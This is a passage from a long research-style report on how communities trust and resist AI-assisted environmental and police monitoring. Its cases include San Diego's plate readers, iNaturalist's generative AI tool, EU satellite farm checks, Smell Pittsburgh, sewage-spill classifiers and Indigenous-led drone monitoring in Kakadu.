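On 9 December 2025, the San Diego City Council held its first annual review of police technology. Hundreds of people spoke, most of them against the plate readers. After nearly six hours of testimony and debate, the council approved 52 policies unanimously, the streetlights 6–2 and the plate readers 5–3 (ABC 10News, *SD City Council says SDPD can keep using controversial surveillance technologies*). Times of San Diego (2025) and Tamrat agree on the 5–3 count but disagree about how one member voted. Police credited the readers with helping in more than 600 investigations and with a 20% fall in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024, though a before-and-after figure for one city can't show what caused the fall.

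The next day, two council leaders asked the police to look at other plate reader vendors (LaCava and Lee, 2025, *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*). That same month the police department signed up for a trial of another Flock product, which combines investigative data from several sources. It did not tell the board, because the ordinance exempts tools that only analyse data from approved technology. The board learned of the contract four months later from a journalist, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Police said they had never switched the product on and no longer planned to.

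The council reversed itself on 16 November 2026, voting 7–0 against the plate readers and 5–2 against the streetlight cameras. It renewed dozens of other police technologies the same night. The cameras and readers came under the same contract, worth nearly $12 million, and the cameras could not be separated from it (Balc, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*, 2026). One member who had supported the readers, Stephen Whitburn, had changed his mind before the vote. Two more followed when news broke that internal affairs officers had used the readers to track a colleague and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly involved. The department replied that its policy allowed such searches in misconduct cases and that it had made them in six investigations (NBC 7 San Diego, *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract*, 2026).

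The second shutdown differed from the first in how the decision reached the council, although *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by coalition member PANA, treats it as a repeat. In 2020 nothing obliged the council to look at the cameras again, so opponents had to force a decision. By 2026 the law put the question on the agenda every year. The advisory board lost the contested votes in 2023 and 2025, but its findings stayed on the record, and the yearly vote gave two members who wanted to change sides a chance to do so. Where a river authority or farm agency does the monitoring, a permission that expires may be worth more to residents than a seat on a panel.

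### iNaturalist and the Google grant

Users of iNaturalist photograph wild plants and animals and help each other identify them. A computer vision model has long suggested species from the pictures. On 10 June 2025, the nonprofit that runs the platform announced a $1.5 million grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, to build a generative AI tool. The tool would explain why a picture might show a particular species, apparently by summarising tips that volunteers had written in comments. Users protested on the platform's blog and forum and on social media, and some said they would delete their accounts, according to Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*.

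Some users objected to the energy use, water use and mining behind generative AI, which fit poorly with a platform devoted to nature. Others feared that the tool would confidently make false statements, or thought that it would devalue the taxonomists whose knowledge it used. In *What is this*, the main forum thread on the grant, one critic wrote that they would oppose the tool even if it produced no carbon emissions, because a language model, unlike a person identifying a beetle, has no reasons for its answer. Many critics were happy with the existing computer vision, which can misidentify a species but can't invent an argument for its answer because it matches images and doesn't generate text.

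Supporters on the same thread doubted that this difference mattered. They argued that a beginner who accepts a wrong name from the current model makes the same mistake as one who accepts a wrong explanation, and that nobody had proposed removing the current model. They also pointed out that nobody had seen the tool yet. One user thought that a tip such as "check whether this part is black or white" would make people look harder at the photograph, while a finished explanation would make them stop looking. This claim could be tested, and the contrast resembles the one between the bumblebee and bird apps that researchers have studied with volunteers.

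iNaturalist apologised within days. "We really screwed up the communication on this", its representative wrote in *What is this*, adding that the platform had always depended on grants of this kind and that Google would get nothing in return except some reflected glory. The organisation promised to keep human identification, to give Google no special access to users' data, and to drop the tool if it proved unhelpful, inaccurate or too costly to the environment. Scientific American found that some users remained unsatisfied, since the messages left unclear whether and how iNaturalist would still use generative AI.

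The organisation then changed its source of comments, starting with those written by its own staff and asking a small group of experienced identifiers for permission to use theirs. iNaturalist (2025) released the result on 3 December as a demonstration separate from the main site. Twenty-eight volunteers and four staff members contributed about 1.27 million comments. Staff removed very short comments and those on observations that nobody had identified to species, and kept only species with at least 50 comments from at least three people. That left about 44,000 comments, or 3.5%, on 173 species, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised the comments on the top 150. Each summary linked to the comments behind it, and iNaturalist published estimates of the energy, carbon and water used.

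The replies were still divided. A comment calling it a fantastic application of AI got 24 likes, and one begging for a community-written wiki instead got 49. Likes are only a rough measure of opinion, and forum users are a small part of a platform with millions of users. One identifier wrote that reading about how good AI is "lowers my motivation to identify", but admitted that this was a feeling, not knowledge. Others thought the links to original comments were the useful part and the summaries added little.

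The most informative reply in *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist's Community Expertise* came from a volunteer who used the demonstration to learn to identify a common ladybird, *Hippodamia convergens*. The volunteer confirmed a number of sightings from the two converging lines behind the head, then discovered that related species can have the same lines. The contributors' comments had mostly compared this ladybird with a different genus, so the summary did too. Asking permission may have made this gap more likely, since 32 people will have discussed fewer lookalikes than the whole community. Projects that ask for consent should expect some loss of quality, which they can reduce by persuading more people to join.

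A forum user who had seen iNaturalist's presentation to the Google programme guessed that this version would never reach the main site. The argument about leadership lasted longer than the one about the tool. iNaturalist's forum lists 242 replies, the latest in February 2026, to a thread asking whether the directors were paying enough attention to users. Work on the computer vision model continued, with a new version released in July 2026, when nearly 50,000 accounts added observations for Moth Week (iNaturalist (2026)). People had clearly not left the platform, but these figures can't show whether the most skilled identifiers contributed less. iNaturalist (2026) also reported passing 4 million accounts with a verifiable observation, but this is a running total that doesn't fall when people stop contributing.

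### Satellite checks on European farms

Farmers in the European Union declare what they grow on each parcel, and their subsidies depend partly on these declarations. Inspectors used to visit about 5% of claimants a year, so an average farmer might see one every twenty years. Since 2023, governments have had to run an area monitoring system that follows parcels throughout the season.

Some of the EU's Sentinel satellites photograph the same ground every few days, and others use radar, which works through cloud. Software compares the sequence of images with what the declared land use should look like. For example, a hay meadow gets steadily greener in spring and loses much of that green abruptly when the farmer mows it. If the scheme requires mowing by the end of July and the drop appears in June, the parcel gets a green flag. If the images clearly show no drop, it gets a red one. A yellow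 flag means the images are inconclusive, perhaps because the field is too small or the cloud too persistent.

Small fields are hard to monitor because the sharpest Sentinel images used for this work have pixels ten metres wide. A strip 20 metres wide and 100 metres long has the area of 20 pixels, but unless its edges line up with the grid, only about nine pixels lie entirely inside it. The other pixels mix the farmer's crop with a neighbour's field or a hedge.

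After an unclear or adverse result, the farmer usually has to send geotagged photographs through an app, and an official may visit if the photographs don't settle the question. A mid-season alert can help the farmer correct a mistaken claim before losing money, but it also moves some of the checking from the agency to the farmer.

That work falls unevenly. If the system wrongly queried 5% of compliant parcels a year, a farmer on the plain with two large fields would answer a false query about once in ten years, while a hill farmer with the same area in 40 small plots would answer about two a year. The gap would probably be wider, since errors are also more likely on small and steep plots. The steep plots and poor phone reception that Italian farming associations complained about tend to occur in the same valleys. Some older farmers will also need a relative or a paid adviser to operate the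 app, and Ireland's 2020 Census of Agriculture found that about a third of farm holders were 65 or older.

The associations' complaints show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because annoyed members complain and farmers whose parcels turn green have nothing to report. The European Court of Auditors' report *Using new imaging technologies to monitor the Common Agricultural Policy* (2020) assessed progress instead, judging it steady overall but slower for environmental and climate requirements. Satellites could confirm that a farmer had planted a field sooner than they could confirm that the planting did any good, so farmers first encountered the technology as a check on their payments. A useful figure that is still missing is the share of queries resolved in the farmer's favour, broken down by the size and slope of the plot. As with the false flags in Wisconsin, an overall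 accuracy figure would not show this.

Farmers have mostly resisted satellite checks by complaining through farming organisations, because refusing a check means giving up the subsidy. The farmers who blocked roads across Europe in early 2024 were angry about prices, imports and paperwork in general, and satellites were at most a small part of their complaint. The EU responded by exempting farms of up to ten hectares from checks and penalties on the environmental conditions attached to their payments. This helped many of the farmers who struggle most with paperwork but reduced environmental oversight, and the EU continued to use satellites to check what they declared.

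### Cameras in Corbett Tiger Reserve

Officials in Corbett Tiger Reserve, a protected forest in northern India, use camera traps and drones to monitor wildlife and guard against poaching. Women from nearby villages collect firewood and grass there. Simlai and Sandbrook (2024) studied how the technology affected these women in *Gendered Forests*. Simlai spent 14 months in the area and interviewed 270 people.

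For many of the women, the forest had been a place to talk freely, away from the men who dominated village life. The women could see the cameras installed to protect tigers but couldn't tell who was watching or listening, so they talked and sang more quietly. Because singing warns elephants and tigers that people are coming, this made the women more likely to surprise a tiger.

A camera trap photographed a woman relieving herself in the forest, and the picture ended up in local social media groups. Villagers broke and burned the camera traps they could find. Women also described rangers flying drones over them to frighten them out of the forest, where they had a right to gather.

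Nobody had asked the women where the cameras should go or what should happen to pictures of people. Sandbrook's earlier survey of researchers who use camera traps had found the same lack of planning. A rule that staff delete such images on the day they find them might have prevented the humiliation. It would have done little about the women's quietness near the cameras, because a woman walking past one can't tell that the rule exists.

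Fourteen months of interviews can uncover harms that a questionnaire would miss, particularly when speaking openly is risky. They can't establish how often rangers misuse drones, or whether women near other reserves feel the same. The study is still a serious warning against judging acceptance by complaints, because a manager who counted broken cameras before the photograph spread would have concluded that the villagers didn't mind.

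### Late disclosure, change of purpose and lack of control

San Diego counts as two cases when comparing causes, because the city disclosed the second system before installing it.

| Case | Late disclosure | Change of purpose | Lack of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 2016–2020 | Yes: most residents learned of the cameras in 2019 | Yes: from traffic and energy to policing | Residents had none, and the city couldn't switch the cameras off |
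| San Diego, 2023–2026 | Partly: police named the purpose early, but the vendors, a leak and some uses late | In the end: from tracking suspects to tracking a colleague and a victim | An advisory board that the council could overrule |
| iNaturalist | No tool existed yet, but the grant was already settled | Yes, for critics: tips written for people would feed a model | None over the grant; contributors to the demonstration could refuse |
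| EU farm checks | No | No: both old and new checks policed subsidies | Farmers can answer a query, but can't refuse the check and keep the money |
| Corbett | The cameras were visible, but not who saw the pictures | Yes: from tigers to women | None |

Late disclosure increased the resistance in San Diego, which fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that people react worse when somebody else exposes the use of AI. But it can't fully explain the resistance, because the city announced the 2023 cameras as police cameras before it had a contract, and the opposition still grew larger than in 2020. National politics was part of the reason, since many speakers feared that federal immigration officers would get the data. Early disclosure also gave opponents time to organise, which is one of its purposes.

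The evidence is strongest for change of purpose, because in one case it altered behaviour while other conditions stayed much the same. San Diego's council had the same vendor and ordinance between December 2025 and November 2026, and its members had long known about the leak. Two of the members who switched did so after learning whom the police had tracked. But they were under pressure from a crowded gallery, so their statements may not give the full reason, and Whitburn had switched without that news.

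People can feel that a project's purpose has changed even when its written terms have not. The 2016 contract mentioned public safety, and the police policy arguably covered internal investigations. On iNaturalist's forum, one user argued that members had already accepted broad terms covering uses like the new tool, and that anyone who disagreed could only leave. These arguments may all be legally sound, but they didn't satisfy people whose expectations came from a fact sheet about parking or from years of swapping tips with strangers.

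An agency planning to use forest microphones to detect chainsaws could learn from San Diego's experience. The microphones will also record conversations, and a later official will probably want the recordings. A promise not to listen depends on who holds office. Software that discards speech on the device, a short deletion period and a separate power switch would be harder to reverse than a promise. San Diego had only the short deletion period.

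Lack of control appears in every row of the table, but that is not enough to show it is the root cause of resistance. Nearly all monitoring is outside the control of the people it observes, and most of it provokes no visible protest, so lack of control would appear in almost any set of cases. It probably affects the form resistance takes more than whether it occurs. iNaturalist's volunteers could withdraw their labour, and San Diego's residents could press elected officials. Italian farmers who needed the subsidy complained, and villagers in Corbett, whom nobody had consulted, burned the equipment.

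Published cases also over-represent conflict. Reporters have little reason to write about a river sensor that nobody minds, and researchers studying resistance go to places where they have heard of it. As a rough indication of scale, Flock says that more than 5,000 communities use its products, while ABC 10News counted 20 places that voted to disable, reject or drop them in 2025. Even if all 20 had been customers, that is about one in 250. But a lack of conflict can also be misleading, as in San Diego from 2016 to 2018, when few residents knew that the streetlights had cameras.

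## Cases in which communities run or share the monitoring

The people monitored by San Diego's streetlights and Corbett's cameras had almost no control over the monitoring. In other projects, people affected by pollution or damaged land collect the data, run the analysis or choose what to monitor, and organisers often expect this to build trust. That expectation is hard to test, partly because someone can trust a project and its data while losing trust in the officials who receive the data. Most of the evidence also comes from case reports, usually by people who built the systems.

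### Residents who report what they smell and see

A Pittsburgh resident who woke to a smell of rotten eggs could phone the county health department, but had no way of finding out whether the neighbours had smelled it too. Cross, Dille and colleagues (2019), in *Smell Pittsburgh*, describe an app that Carnegie Mellon University developed with residents and local clean-air groups, who helped to word its questions. It works like this:

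1. A resident rates the smell from 1 to 5 and can describe it and any symptoms. The app adds the time and place.
2. The app sends the report to the health department and puts it on a public map, slightly displaced for privacy, beside official readings of wind and fine particles.
3. A model compares past reports with hourly readings from twelve government monitoring stations. It predicts "smell events", which are bursts of bad reports within the next eight hours.
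4. If the model predicts an event, the app alerts users and asks them to report what they smell.
5. Every Sunday night the system trains a new model on the latest data.

Cross and colleagues tested the model on daytime data from weeks not used to train it. About 87% of the events it predicted happened, and it predicted 59% of the events that happened. Alerts were therefore usually right, but someone with asthma couldn't assume the air was clean when there was no alert.

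An event is defined as a burst of reports, so an alert that prompts users to report can help make its own prediction come true. In the two hours after a correct prediction, users typically sent 16 reports, compared with 3 when the model had missed an event. The worst smells are probably easier to predict, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for pollution levels and time of day. They decided against sending alerts to a random half of users because the community would have thought it unethical to withhold air quality information, and the experiment could have broken the trust between residents and scientists. Such concerns may help explain why community projects produce so few experiments.

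The app collected 8,720 reports in 2017, while the health department had received 796 complaints in 2016, 45% of them without a location. In July 2018, activists took a 230-foot printed scroll of more than 11,000 reports to a Board of Health meeting. In response, the department's deputy director for environmental health promised stricter standards for coke plants, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. Cross and colleagues did not measure whether the smells became less frequent afterwards.

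A survey asked 25 app users, recruited through advocacy groups, how confident they were that they could do something about air quality. The median rose from 3.50 to 4.13 on a five-point scale, but users gave both ratings at the same time, recalling how they had felt before using the app. The scale did not cover trust in the health department. One user trusted the app's figures more than the department's. Another wondered "why bother?" after sending dozens of reports over a year and never hearing from the department.

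In Ghana, reporting environmental damage can be dangerous. Africanews (2025) quotes the president of JAGA, a community group that opposes illegal gold mining, as saying that people who make their living from mining threaten the members' lives. EcoScan AI, an initiative of a Ghanaian foundation, lets people report suspected environmental crime anonymously over WhatsApp, in words or pictures. AI tools then extract the main details and flag patterns and places of concern. Trained local analysts check and categorise everything before it is shared. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Crime Enforcement* (2026) reports that the pilot brought in over 100 reports and trained more than 20 young analysts.

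That is about five reports per analyst, so careful checking was feasible, as it might not be with 10,000 reports. The account doesn't give the share of reports that the analysts confirmed, or mention any case in which the authorities acted on a report. According to the account, the scheme built trust through anonymity, which makes sense where miners threaten their critics, but no survey of the people who sent reports is cited. WhatsApp accounts are tied to phone numbers, so reporters presumably still have to rely on the organisers to keep their numbers private.

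Anonymity also makes reports harder to check. Swedish officials who doubt a wildlife sighting can phone the observer, whose track record they may know, but EcoScan's analysts have to rely more on the photograph and their knowledge of the area. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime warns that AI enforcement tools in general may target small, visible offenders and miss the networks behind them. This could apply to EcoScan, because a villager can photograph a man digging for gold in a riverbed but not the person who buys it.

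### Campaigners who check the official record

English water companies are allowed to release untreated sewage into rivers when exceptional rain fills the storm tanks at a treatment works. They report most pollution incidents themselves, so the official record depends heavily on them. Hammond, Suttie and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of untreated sewage discharges to watercourses using machine learning*, looked for spills missing from that record. Peter Hammond campaigns with Windrush Against Sewage Pollution (WASP), a local group, and one of his co-authors also came from the group.

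The team used the British version of the Aarhus right to environmental information to request data from a water company. Replies were due within 20 working days but could take twice as long. The team eventually obtained flow readings taken every 15 minutes over more than 8,000 days at two unnamed treatment works. The flow of treated water normally peaks in the morning and evening, but it levels off during a spill because treatment continues at a steady rate while the surplus goes into the river.

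Hammond and colleagues compared the shapes of these curves using software they had for comparing the shapes of faces in medical research. They trained a classifier for each works, using 917 days in total for which monitors had recorded when the storm tanks overflowed. They then applied the classifiers to 7,160 earlier days with no reported spills, and 926 looked like spill days.

Some of the 926 flagged days may not have had spills. On their training data, the classifiers wrongly flagged about 5% of normal days at one works and 2% at the other. At those rates, roughly 220 of the 926 flags would be false, and classifiers usually do worse on new data. But storm tank alarms corroborated 455 of the flagged days, and in a blind test on 87 later days at the larger works, the classifier agreed with the spill monitor 93% of the time. The main finding, that hundreds of spills had gone unreported,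 therefore looks secure, though the exact number is uncertain.

Two other findings were more legally important. At the smaller works, more than half of the monitored spills began while the outflow was below 80% of the rate that the permit required the works to treat before spilling. At the larger works, the classifier found a nearly continuous 60-day spill in the winter of 2013–14. A member of the public had twice reported sewage fungus in the river before the Environment Agency, England's pollution regulator, visited. The agency recorded damage along 1.5 kilometres of water but did not prosecute.

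In November 2021, the Environment Agency and Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator, announced investigations into the water companies. The Environment Agency (2022) says that companies had admitted possible breaches after it made them install new monitors. Ofwat also attributes its investigation to the companies' admissions, so the investigations can't simply be credited to the campaigners. The new monitors measured the flow that sewage works send to full treatment. Hammond and colleagues had found that the two works did not record this flow.

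In March, Ofwat (2026) proposed a £44.7 million package for Welsh Water, the seventh case in its investigation, which took the total above £300 million. In July it closed an eighth case, against Severn Trent, which admitted breaches but paid no penalty because it had already invested in improvements (Severn Trent, 2026). Waite (2026), in *Severn Trent escapes fine in UK wastewater probe as reduces spills*, reports that two cases remained open. The Environment Agency's criminal investigation, which covers more than 2,200 works, has moved more slowly, and the agency was still reviewing evidence in February 2025 (Environment Agency, 2025). Rigley reports that the agency has separately opened 96 criminal investigations into water companies since April 2025.

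The campaigners could still have influenced the regulators through publicity and Parliament. Hammond gave evidence to MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee, and Parliament's records list him as a WASP witness at a later hearing where Ofwat's chief executive and the water minister also appeared. But nobody can say how far the regulators would have gone without the campaign.

Hammond later found that the official spill monitors miss spills. The New Statesman describes sewage entering the River Derwent for hundreds of hours while the monitor recorded no spill. The classifiers in the original method learned from such monitors. If some of the "normal" training days were really spill days, the classifiers would have learned to overlook similar days, and the figure of 926 could be too low.

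Independent analysis gave people living near these rivers better evidence, and much of that evidence gave them reason to trust the companies and the regulator less. The distrust has continued. In Geographical's *The whistleblower who says England's pollution watchdog buried the evidence* (2026), one former insider alleges that the Environment Agency has obstructed investigations for years. MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee have also asked for better checks on the companies' own figures in *Reforming the water sector* (2026).

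### Indigenous control in Kakadu

Indigenous Traditional Owners manage Kakadu National Park in northern Australia jointly with a government agency, Parks Australia. The Bininj people had watched good hunting areas disappear under para grass, a weed that farmers introduced as cattle feed, and wanted to bring back the magpie geese that they eat. According to CIO's *CSIRO, Microsoft project combines AI with Indigenous knowledge to protect national parks*, researchers spent 18 months learning Traditional Owners' priorities before the AI project began. NESP's *Keeping Country healthy in Kakadu National Park* (2020), from the Australian government's environmental research programme, reports that Bininj and Mungguy people chose to monitor geese, turtles and the health of important sites.

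Indigenous rangers direct drones over the wetlands, and a Microsoft image model analyses the video (Microsoft). People label and interpret the images using Indigenous and scientific knowledge. Rangers see the results on a dashboard designed with Traditional Owners (Government News) and use them to manage the weed. The researchers and Indigenous participants also developed protocols for the drones together, and NESP's *Using Bininj/Mungguy indicators to monitor the health of Country* (2021) includes a study of them.

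The Canberra Times reports that the number of magpie geese rose from 50 to 1,800 within a year. The published count has no comparison wetland, and geese move with the water, so some of the rise could have other causes. Removing para grass presumably helped, but the AI only helped people see where the grass was, and a ranger with a map might have done much of the same work, though more slowly.

The partners describe the project as Indigenous-led, and its early decisions support that description, since Traditional Owners chose the problem and the indicators. On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, it looks like partnership. Microsoft supplied the model, and *Managing Country*, published by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists government bodies and Microsoft among the supporters. As evidence that the project works, a CSIRO scientist says that after the researchers leave,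 "the rangers are still using the information" (CSIRO). Continued use is a better sign of trust than praise, although rangers may also use the dashboard because it is part of their job.

Many Indigenous communities want control over the data as well as the project. *Community Monitoring of Natural Resource Systems and the Environment* (Danielsen, Eicken and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, sets out the CARE principles, which place obligations on researchers, governments, funders and anyone else who holds Indigenous data. The last column of the table applies these principles to an invented drone project.

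| Principle | What it asks | In a drone project |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The community gains from the data | Weed maps help people restore places where they hunt |
| Authority to control | The community decides who collects, sees and reuses the data | Traditional Owners can forbid flights over a ceremonial site |
| Responsibility | Those who handle the data support the community and account for what they do | The software company reports how it used the footage and trains rangers |
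| Ethics | The community's rights and wellbeing come first, including in later uses | Footage of weeds doesn't train an unrelated model without consent |

CARE can conflict with the open-science ideal that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data) and reusable. An open map of goose nests, for example, would help ecologists but could also lead poachers to the nests. CARE lets the community decide whether to share its data, so outsiders will sometimes be unable to check a result. Passwords and restricted access help, but Danielsen and colleagues caution that these can fail and that it is hard to foresee every use of data after its release.

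### Preparing for a dispute over a data centre

The newest of these systems, built at the University of North Carolina and described by Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) in *EJAI*, helps residents use measurements taken by others when a company wants to build a data centre nearby. It takes no measurements of its own. The tool is for people involved in disputes like those in North Carolina, where Raleigh's city council voted 7–1 on 6 October 2026 to pause approvals for certain large data centres for six months, and other local governments also adopted pauses.

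A resident selects a county on a map and sees information such as its water stress, existing data centres and quotations from public comments. The resident can then ask a question, which a language model answers from a library of documents. It cites its sources and lists missing evidence, such as how much water the planned site would use. The resident can also start a debate over the same evidence between two characters, an Environmental Advocate and a Corporate Executive, which the tool then summarises.

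The researchers first tested the tool on 21 questions. The evidence it retrieved supported 98.4% of the factual claims in its ordinary answers (126 of 128) according to one AI judge, and 90.6% according to a stricter one. When the researchers withheld evidence that an answer needed, the tool's answers noted the gap in 32 of 33 cases. The characters did less well. The Corporate Executive covered only 23 of the 27 points it should have, leaving out evidence that didn't suit its role, while the Environmental Advocate covered all 27. The Executive also produced 14 of the 20 unsupported claims in the tests with characters, including one that data centres use recycled water for cooling. A resident who repeated that claim at a public meeting could damage their own case.

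Fifteen people then played residents preparing for a town hall meeting. Each spent eight minutes with a map and documents, eight with those plus an ordinary chatbot, and eight with the full tool.

| What participants did | Map and documents | With chatbot | Full tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked a claim or source | 5 | 12 | 21 |
| Accepted an answer without checking | 6 | 13 | 5 |

People apparently checked more when the tool showed its sources and both sides of the argument, but the study was so small that the researchers treat its counts as descriptive. Local evidence such as public testimony came up less often with the full tool (47 times) than with either of the other versions (over 70 each). The arguing characters may have distracted people from what real residents had said.

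Participants also doubted some sources more than others. One questioned a claim because it came from Google, while another accepted the map's figures because they "felt, like, official." Some found the characters useful for rehearsing an argument, but one called them stock characters and another thought the characters had reached their conclusions before looking at the evidence. One participant took agreement between the two characters as a sign that a claim might be true, but both run on the same model and use the same documents, so they can easily make the same mistake.

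This is the weakest case of community control. The researchers chose the documents in the tool's library, which held 77 corporate reports and disclosures but only 44 public comments, from three counties. They admit that basing answers on this library may favour companies. The tool has no channel to the officials who make the decisions. It also runs on a commercial AI model, so it depends on the kind of data centres it helps people question.

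### Money, upkeep and official response

Communities can lose control of monitoring when grant funding ends. Territory Q reports that Healthy Country AI, a related programme involving five Indigenous organisations, had three years of funding for work that its leaders expected to take at least five years. Models also need upkeep. Hammond and colleagues found that a classifier trained at one treatment works performed poorly at the other, so checking thousands of works in England might require a separate model for each one, or at least for each type.

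| System | Who runs or supports it | What officials did | Evidence about trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell Pittsburgh | Carnegie Mellon University, with help from the Heinz Endowments, a foundation | Promised stricter rules for coke plants | Users' comments; the survey measured confidence, not trust |
| EcoScan AI | A Ghanaian foundation | No action reported | Organisers' statement that anonymity builds trust |
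| Sewage detection | Academics and a local campaign group | Investigated companies, citing the companies' own admissions | None |
| Kakadu | Traditional Owners, public agencies and Microsoft | Rangers use the results to manage the wetlands | Accounts from organisers and participants |
| EJAI | University of North Carolina | No link to officials | Comments and behaviour of 15 people in a simulation |

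Kakadu is the only one of the five cases where the people who receive the results can act on them directly, which probably matters more than the quality of the model. In a review of community monitoring that mostly covers projects without AI, Danielsen and colleagues find that the data are often good. Community members with only primary schooling produced results closely similar to those of trained scientists who patrolled the same 34 tropical forest sites. Officials may still ignore the findings, some because they doubt the quality of the data and others because they fear losing control over decisions. Some studies find that community monitoring prompts far more interventions than conventional monitoring, while others find no effect on decisions beyond the local level.

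The review describes other common failures. Outside donors or researchers start many schemes as short pilots that don't last. Organisers assume that people will take part when they may not, and local elites can take over. Schemes tend to last longest when they fit into people's daily work and existing local institutions. When the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted research in the Arctic, Indigenous experts and other residents kept monitoring programmes going.

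Monitoring can be dangerous. Attackers killed more than 2,200 people who were defending land or the environment in 57 countries between 2002 and 2020, though nobody knows how many of them were monitoring at the time. Public maps of recent forest loss may add to the danger for people who go to investigate. Forest monitors in Cambodia often receive death threats, so the openness that protects monitors in Pittsburgh could put them at greater risk.

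Governments can also use community monitoring as a reason to stop doing their own. Danielsen and colleagues note that it can strengthen local power while also helping a state withdraw from collecting good environmental data. If residents check their river every week because the regulator won't, they have gained influence, but they are also doing unpaid work that their taxes were supposed to cover.

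### Control and trust

In none of the five cases was trust measured both before and after people gained control. The randomised trials of community monitoring in six countries found that residents became more satisfied with the resource, but being satisfied with a forest is different from trusting the people who manage it. Danielsen and colleagues discuss a study of ten programmes in which decision-makers expected greater trust to be a benefit, but describe that evidence as very limited.

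The cases suggest that control over monitoring has a more modest effect, helping people decide whom to trust. Users of the Pittsburgh app could see that neighbours had smelled the same thing, and some became impatient with a health department that didn't reply. English campaigners obtained evidence against the companies and the regulator. Both responses fit the idea of warranted trust better than the idea that involvement improves people's opinion of officials. The same app might have raised trust in the health department if the department had answered every report and cleaned up the coke plants.

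Control within a community can also rest with a few people. In Pittsburgh, 9% of the app's users supplied more than half of the reports, and sewage detection depended on a few people who could write classifiers, whom everyone else has to trust. JAGA's president says that illegal miners see its members as enemies, so a villager who sends a photograph to local analysts may reasonably wonder whether any of them are related to the miners. A project can build trust among the people who run it and lose trust among the people it reports on, and a survey of its members would show only the gain.

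Simple comparisons are also misleading because communities tend to start their own monitoring when they already distrust the authorities. A survey might therefore find less trust in places with community projects even if the projects had increased it. A waiting-list trial that gave whole cities an app like Pittsburgh's in random order could separate the effect of the projects from that of existing distrust. Every city would eventually get the app, which might satisfy people who object to withholding information. The researchers would also need to record how often each department replied and what it did, to tell a failure of community control from a failure of the officials.

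## Who trusts the monitoring, who takes part and whose places are measured

Community projects mostly survey their own members. Opinion polls also reach people who would never join such a project, but hardly any cover AI-driven environmental monitoring, so the closest evidence is about weather forecasts, fraud detection and farm software. Records of who volunteers and where sensors are located do cover the environment, but some people and places barely appear in them.

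### What the public accepts

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults from June 2025. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so the panel is a better guide to public opinion than one that people sign up for themselves. Pew asked how big a role AI "should play" in various tasks and put each task to about half of the sample. These are some of the answers, in percent, from the full results (Pew Research Center, 2025).

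| Task | Big role | Small role | No role | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35 | 39 | 12 | 14 |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35 | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 32 | 38 | 15 | 14 |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23 | 38 | 22 | 17 |
| Selecting a jury | 5 | 28 | 47 | 19 |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4 | 23 | 60 | 13 |

Americans gave Pew almost the same answers about using AI to forecast the weather and to search for benefit fraud, so they don't seem to object to AI in enforcement as such. More of them oppose using it to identify suspects. Finding manure in a satellite image is more like searching for fraud, while concluding that a particular farmer broke the law is more like identifying a suspect, though Pew asked about neither.

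"Small role" can also mean several things. The report's headline figure of 74% for weather forecasting includes both people who want AI to do a lot and people who might only want it to check a human forecaster's work.

Respondents may also have been thinking of other people's fraud. When Pew asked half of the sample to imagine learning that an AI program would decide their loan application, 57% said they would feel more negative about applying and 8% more positive. A farmer whose subsidy depends on a satellite check is in much the same position. In the same survey, 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in August 2024.

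Answers also depend on who uses the data and how the question describes the purpose. DSIT (2026), the British government's science and technology department, surveyed 30,698 UK adults between November 2025 and March 2026. When the purpose was to uncover patterns and trends, 75% were comfortable with the public sector using data, but only 54% were comfortable with businesses doing so. When the purpose was to make better decisions and deliver services, the figures were 79% for the public sector and 77% for businesses. The gap fell from 21 points to two, probably because it is hard to object to better decisions. A water company could therefore make public support for its sensors look stronger by using the second wording.

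British confidence in AI weather forecasts is much lower than the American figures suggest. In a Met Office survey of 6,000 UK adults, 11% were very confident in machine-learning forecasts and 30% in established methods, according to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*. Meteorological Technology International reports that about 78% rated physics-based models as accurate for daily and severe weather, compared with about 45% for AI-generated forecasts. The two countries may not disagree much, because Pew asked whether AI should have a role, and someone can support that while doubting a forecast that AI produced alone.

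The British respondents seem to doubt AI forecasts more than the forecasts deserve. Michael Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, through early September, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. The respondents were judging everyday forecasts, not hurricane forecasts, but they had little information to judge them by. The Met Office has used some machine learning for years, so many respondents have presumably relied on it without knowing.

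The closest poll on wildlife recording comes from Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that uses AI to study how animals communicate. *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication* reports that 77% of respondents to the nonprofit's global survey wanted "nature's voices" to inform environmental laws. This shows goodwill towards animals more than trust in AI that identifies birds by their songs. It also doesn't show whether people would want microphones in their local woods.

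### Farmers and their data

Pollsters survey farmers separately, usually about tools they might buy rather than systems that monitor them. Two 2026 surveys seem to conflict. RFD News' *Farm AI Adoption Grows While Trust Questions Remain* (2026) describes one by the agency MorganMyers, in which 75% of farmers and ranchers had used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini to support their operations. Use was highest among dairy producers, younger farmers and larger farms. Purdue University's *High Input-Cost Concerns Continue to Weigh on Farmer Sentiment* (2026) describes the other, in which 52% of 400 US farmers saw no meaningful benefit in AI or data-driven tools.

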